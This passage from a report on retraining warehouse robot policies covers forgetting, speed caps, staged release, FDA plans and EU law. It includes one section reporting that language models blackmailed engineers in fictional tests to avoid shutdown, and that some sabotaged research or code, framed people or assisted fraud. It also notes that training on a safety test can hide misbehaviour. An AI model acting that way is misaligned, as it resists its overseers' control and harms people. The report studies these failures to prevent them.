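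This presumption would give a nuclear company much of the benefit of a safe harbour. If its risk was already below 1 in a million a year, ONR would rarely ask for more, which is close to what happens now. The company could probably ignore most small improvements. A very cheap and effective new safeguard might still count as a compelling reason, though the recommendation leaves that open. The direction would be addressed to regulators, so a court hearing an injured worker's claim could decide differently. Fingleton also wants the government to review the definition of tolerable risk periodically, so that level could change.

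The presumption would depend on the risk that people face now. To use a similar rule, the warehouse company would need evidence from its present robots, aisles and pickers, which a figure recorded in training could not provide. The company would not qualify anyway, because its pickers' risk of 1 in 25,000 a year is 40 times too high.

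## Retraining and proving safety again

A company that decides to make its robots safer must still choose how. After a swinging trolley crushed a picker's foot, the warehouse's engineers could add trolley contacts to the cost function and retrain the policy. They could also add a control measure outside the policy, return to an earlier version, or withdraw the robots.

| Response | When it suits | Main weakness |
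|---|---|---|
| Retrain the policy | The policy has learned the wrong behaviour, and controlling it from outside would cost a lot of output | It takes longest and can introduce new faults |
| Add a speed cap, a restricted area or a filter that blocks dangerous commands | The danger is easy to describe and the company needs a quick result | The robots may also slow down where they are safe |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent update caused the fault | The faults that the update fixed come back |
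| Withdraw the robots | The risk is intolerable, or nothing else reduces it quickly enough | The company loses all their output, and the forklifts that replace them carry risks too |

Rolling back to an earlier policy would not help with the trolleys, because every earlier policy ignored them too. Rolling back also restores only the software. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, points out that an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

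A speed cap works whatever the policy tries to do, so engineers can test it fairly quickly. They should still test the cap and the policy together, since a robot that learned to accelerate out of a junction may behave badly when the cap prevents it. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections by a filter can hide an unsafe policy. Engineers should therefore log both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out.

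### Why the company usually owes an interim measure

Suppose retraining and testing will take four months, and trolleys knock into somebody roughly once a month. Without an interim measure, the company should expect four more knocks. A walking-pace cap should prevent three-quarters of them and cost £2,000 a month in lost output. If preventing a knock is worth £4,000, the cap is worth £3,000 a month, which is more than it costs, so the company has to impose it.

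A measure that lasts only four months can be as worthwhile as one that lasts four years, because lost output and prevented injuries both grow with time and the ratio between them stays the same. Only one-off costs, such as the price of a barrier, count for more when the measure is temporary.

If trolleys knock somebody only once every 20 months under the retrained policy, the cap would prevent 0.0375 knocks a month, a benefit of £150. The cap would then cost about 13 times its benefit, so the company could probably lift it.

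### Losing earlier safe behaviour

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. Training on a new task can overwrite what it learned from an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most before. Retraining then minimizes

L_new(θ) + (k/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)².

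L_new is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the policy improves at the new task. θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ_i* is its value before retraining. F_i estimates how strongly the policy's choices depend on that parameter, and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k at 1, moving a parameter by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss if F_i is 10, but only 0.002 if F_i is 0.1. Retraining therefore mostly changes the less important parameters.

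In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried this on an industrial robot arm. The arm first learned in simulation to reach four targets without turning its joints past a safety limit. The researchers then continued training on the real arm and in a realistic simulation, with 100 attempts at each target in turn. They cut the cost limit to a tenth of the original and compared four ways of retraining.

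| What the arm trained for | Without a penalty on changes | With a penalty on changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward rose slightly, but the arm overshot targets and hit its joint limits | Same result |
| Reward and safety | Cost fell and the arm adapted quickly, but it did worse on the other targets | Cost fell more gradually, and the arm did almost as well on the other targets |

Only safety training combined with a penalty improved on the original policy across all four targets. Staying close to the old policy did not keep the arm safe when it trained for reward alone.

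In a harder task, the arm had to guide its gripper to a box without a collision. After retraining with the combined method, the real arm's success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and its average cost fell to zero. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because it comes from only five training runs. The method also relies on real conditions staying within the range covered in the first simulation, and it cannot detect when they don't.

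Josifovski and colleagues found that the EWC penalty slowed correction where the old policy was unsafe. In the warehouse, the robots' habit of swinging trolleys round corners may depend on parameters that EWC treats as important, so a strong penalty could preserve the behaviour that the engineers want to remove.

### Remembering the task but not the safety limit

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared eight training methods on simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed. One robot, a two-legged "half-cheetah", lost a leg, regained it and then lost the other, over eight stages of a million time steps each. A four-legged "ant" was also damaged and repaired. Both had a fixed speed limit, and the half-cheetah incurred a cost of 1 for each time step it spent above the limit.

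The researchers measured forgetting as the reward a robot had lost when it returned to an earlier condition, as a share of the reward it had gained by learning. The table shows four of the methods. PPO and CPO are standard training algorithms, but only CPO accounts for the cost limit. Safe EWC combines PPO with EWC and deducts 5 points of reward for each unit of cost.

| Method | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: cost | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost |
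|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 |

On the ant, adding EWC to PPO cut forgetting by almost two-thirds, but the cost rose by a fifth. Although that rise is small compared with the variation between runs, EWC clearly did not make the robot safe. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already reported that PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO but heavily violated the safety constraint.

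This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because PPO with EWC never trained on the cost and so had no safe behaviour to retain. A third test is more informative. In it, a simulated arm did household tasks beside a coffee mug that it had to avoid tipping over. CPO did train on the cost, but its violations jumped when the task changed from a tap to a button, and again the second time the button task came up, although the rule about the mug never changed.

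Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but its success rate was only 14%, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom completes its task may have fewer chances to knock over a mug. Engineers should therefore check how often a retrained robot completes its task before they conclude that it is safer.

Teams should also measure whether a safety penalty has any effect, rather than trust their code. In a further test on the half-cheetah, Coursey and colleagues added the cost to the training loss instead of deducting it from the reward. They suspect that this penalty was too weak, but the reward, forgetting and cost they report are identical to those for PPO with EWC and no cost penalty, so the added term most likely didn't influence the policy.

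### A fix that covers only the incident

If the engineers update the training by adding only the corner where the accident happened, the robots may learn to slow down only there. Developers of language models have the same problem. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that in fictional test scenarios, models from several developers, including its own Claude models, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

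In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%.

Training on cases like those in the safety test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. If a company trains on its only safety test, it can no longer use that test to check whether the model is safe.

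A less obvious set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked better. It produced the same improvement as the test-like examples with 3 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

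Developers also need to look for failures that nobody has trained against. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model that has learned not to blackmail might still do either.

A robot policy learns very differently from a language model, but the warehouse's engineers can take similar precautions. They should vary the trolleys, loads, corners and people's movements in training, and reserve some layouts and trolleys for testing.

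### Spending the gain on performance

Retraining to an old limit can turn a safety gain into extra output, as with the sensor that halves contacts. Adding a new harm to the cost function can do the same. Suppose the robots cause 12.5 direct contacts and 12 trolley knocks a year, and the engineers put both under one limit of 25. A retrained policy could reduce trolley knocks to 2 but increase direct contacts to 23 and still meet the limit.

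A separate limit for each harm prevents this trade. The constrained Markov decision process allows several cost functions, so the engineers can require

J_C1(π) ≤ d_1 and J_C2(π) ≤ d_2,

where C1 counts direct contacts and C2 counts trolley knocks. They should set d_1 no higher than the present 12.5 a year. They should also choose both limits before they see how much output each candidate policy achieves, since a profitable policy makes a looser limit tempting.

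### Which evidence survives retraining

A retrained policy is a new model, and test results for the old one do not show that the new one is safe. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues explained in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. Under current practice, the developer would have to repeat the whole assessment and write a new safety case.

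The researchers, at the University of York, wanted to make this work proportionate to the change. In their proposal, the developer sets up a monitor, much like a safety performance indicator, for every assumption in the original safety case that could become false. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to change the model, people work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. They then plan the retraining to keep as much of the old evidence valid as possible.

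Sometimes they can avoid retraining by restricting where or how the system operates and narrowing the safety case to match. The warehouse could do this by keeping trolleys out of the narrow aisles.

For a policy retrained to avoid trolley knocks, the warehouse might sort its evidence like this.

| Evidence in the old safety case | Use after retraining |
|---|---|
| Braking distances at each speed and load | Reuse, if the brakes, wheels, floor and top speed stay the same |
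| Accuracy of the force sensor | Reuse for direct contacts; test again for knocks from a trolley |
| Checks that the simulator matches the warehouse | Reuse for the robots; check how simulated trolleys swing |
| The old policy's contact rate | Keep for comparison only |
| Alarm thresholds | Set again from the new test results |

Picardi and colleagues took the idea from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze large parts of a network and retrain the rest. They suggest that a developer may not need to assess the frozen parts again. That argument needs care with a robot policy, because changing only the last few parameters can alter every action the robot takes, even if the rest stay frozen.

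As of 2023, the proposal also lacked a strategy for assessing only part of an incrementally trained model, and guidance on when to gather more data and when to restrict the system's use. A company can use the method to organize its work, but it should not tell an inspector that the method proves which tests the company can skip.

### The order of work

For the trolleys, the company could proceed as follows.

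1. Restate the hazards. The list should include trolleys that hit people, pin them against shelving or shed their loads, and not just the injury that has already happened.
2. Rewrite the cost function and limits. Somebody who knows about injuries should help decide which knocks count, and the company should record its reasons.
3. Retrain, and save each candidate policy with its training data, settings and simulator version.
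4. Test for old hazards as well as new ones, using the robot's complete software and hardware.
5. Release the new policy in stages, with the speed cap and the old policy ready to return.

Engineers often train many candidate policies before one passes a safety test. Suppose an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 unsafe policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh evidence or a statistical correction when engineers reuse a test this way. The simplest precaution is to keep one set of tests for the final candidate and run it only once.

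A simulator can provide far more test shifts than the warehouse. At the present rate of 0.005 direct contacts per shift, 60,000 simulated shifts would produce about 300 contacts, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12%. But that estimate applies only to the simulated warehouse, and Zhou and colleagues stress that simulation alone cannot establish that a physical robot is safe. Engineers also need to test real robots with dummies and loaded trolleys in a closed aisle, including just after a policy switch.

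### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

Zhou and colleagues separate accepting an update from releasing it. Engineers may accept a policy as the best starting point for further training before anyone allows it to drive among people. Releasing it requires a separate decision with stated conditions, such as the aisles, loads and speeds allowed.

The warehouse could first run the new policy on two of its ten robots, during a quiet shift. Together they complete about 38 shifts in four weeks. If the new policy causes a harmful contact every ten shifts, the warehouse has a 98% chance of seeing at least one in that time. If it doubles the present rate, the chance is 32%, compared with 17% for an unchanged policy.

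A month of staged release can therefore catch a disastrous policy but not a moderately worse one. To show with 95% confidence that the contact rate is no higher than it is now, the two robots would need about 600 shifts without a contact, which would take more than a year. The company should combine the staged release with simulator results and with signs of trouble that occur more often than contacts, such as emergency stops. It should then keep checking after all ten robots have the new policy.

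Before the release, the company should write down what would make it return to the old policy and who can order that. It also needs to rehearse the switch. Because the old policy still doesn't account for trolleys, the company must also restore the walking-pace cap when it switches back. If engineers have changed the sensors or other software since the release, they need to check that the old policy still works with them.

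Frequent updates create their own risk. Suppose the checks guarantee that each update has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious injury before the next one. With 12 updates a year, the chance of at least one such injury could be as high as 12%. This is a reason to combine minor improvements into fewer releases, though an urgent safety correction should not wait for the next scheduled release.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

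Retraining may also need a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain permission for certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

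FDA published one version of this guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and another in August 2025, according to the National Law Review. In the 2024 version, FDA advised manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific, testable changes. Examples include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, or accepting images from another scanner model. The manufacturer should link each change to a test and set the pass mark beforehand. The device's intended use must stay the same.

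If a retrained model fails the test agreed in the plan, the manufacturer would depart from the plan by releasing it and would probably need a new application. A device that departs from its authorized plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application too.

Such plans are a practical answer to the objection that a moving standard costs too much. The manufacturer pays for one review instead of several, and a safety improvement can reach patients sooner. FDA has also proposed extending the approach to medical devices generally.

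But a plan permits changes without requiring them. FDA does not consider a manufacturer to have departed from the plan if it decides not to make a planned change. A warehouse company that borrowed the idea would still have to decide under ALARP when an improvement was due, though it could write its review triggers into the plan.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 43 will require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system.

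Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Unplanned retraining can therefore qualify even if its only aim is to make the system safer. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not qualify if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

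A provider might put off a useful correction to avoid the expense of another assessment. The best way to prevent this is to plan from the start for likely corrections, such as a tighter limit, new training data or a wider definition of harm. Until the provider completes any new assessment, it can often reduce the risk by restricting use.

Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. The warehouse company has good reasons to obtain the training code, but it should take advice before using that code on robots in the EU. Since the Digital Omnibus, the main rules for such robots are in the Machinery Regulation, which defines substantial modification separately. Its definition covers unplanned digital changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk and call for certain further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change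 can legally become the manufacturer.

### Liability for updates and missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products, including software, that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

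A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A manufacturer that sells a robot in 2027 could therefore be liable for a faulty policy it sends out in 2029, or for failing to send a necessary correction.

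The Directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue updates, nor does it make the manufacturer liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner failed to install. The warehouse company should record when each safety update arrives, what testing it needs and when the robots receive it. If testing takes several weeks, the company needs an interim measure.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded this defence. That time includes the whole period when the product is within the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer that can still update its robots cannot rely only on what people knew on the day of sale.

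Robots sold before 9 December 2026 generally stay under the older directive, but a later substantial modification may bring them under the new one. The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, but a British maker that sells robots in the EU will have to take account of it.

In one respect, the Directive requires less of a manufacturer than ALARP requires of a duty holder. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better product or update has become available. If an affordable new sensor comes on sale, the maker of older robots might not be liable for leaving it out, while a British company that uses those robots might already have a duty to fit it.
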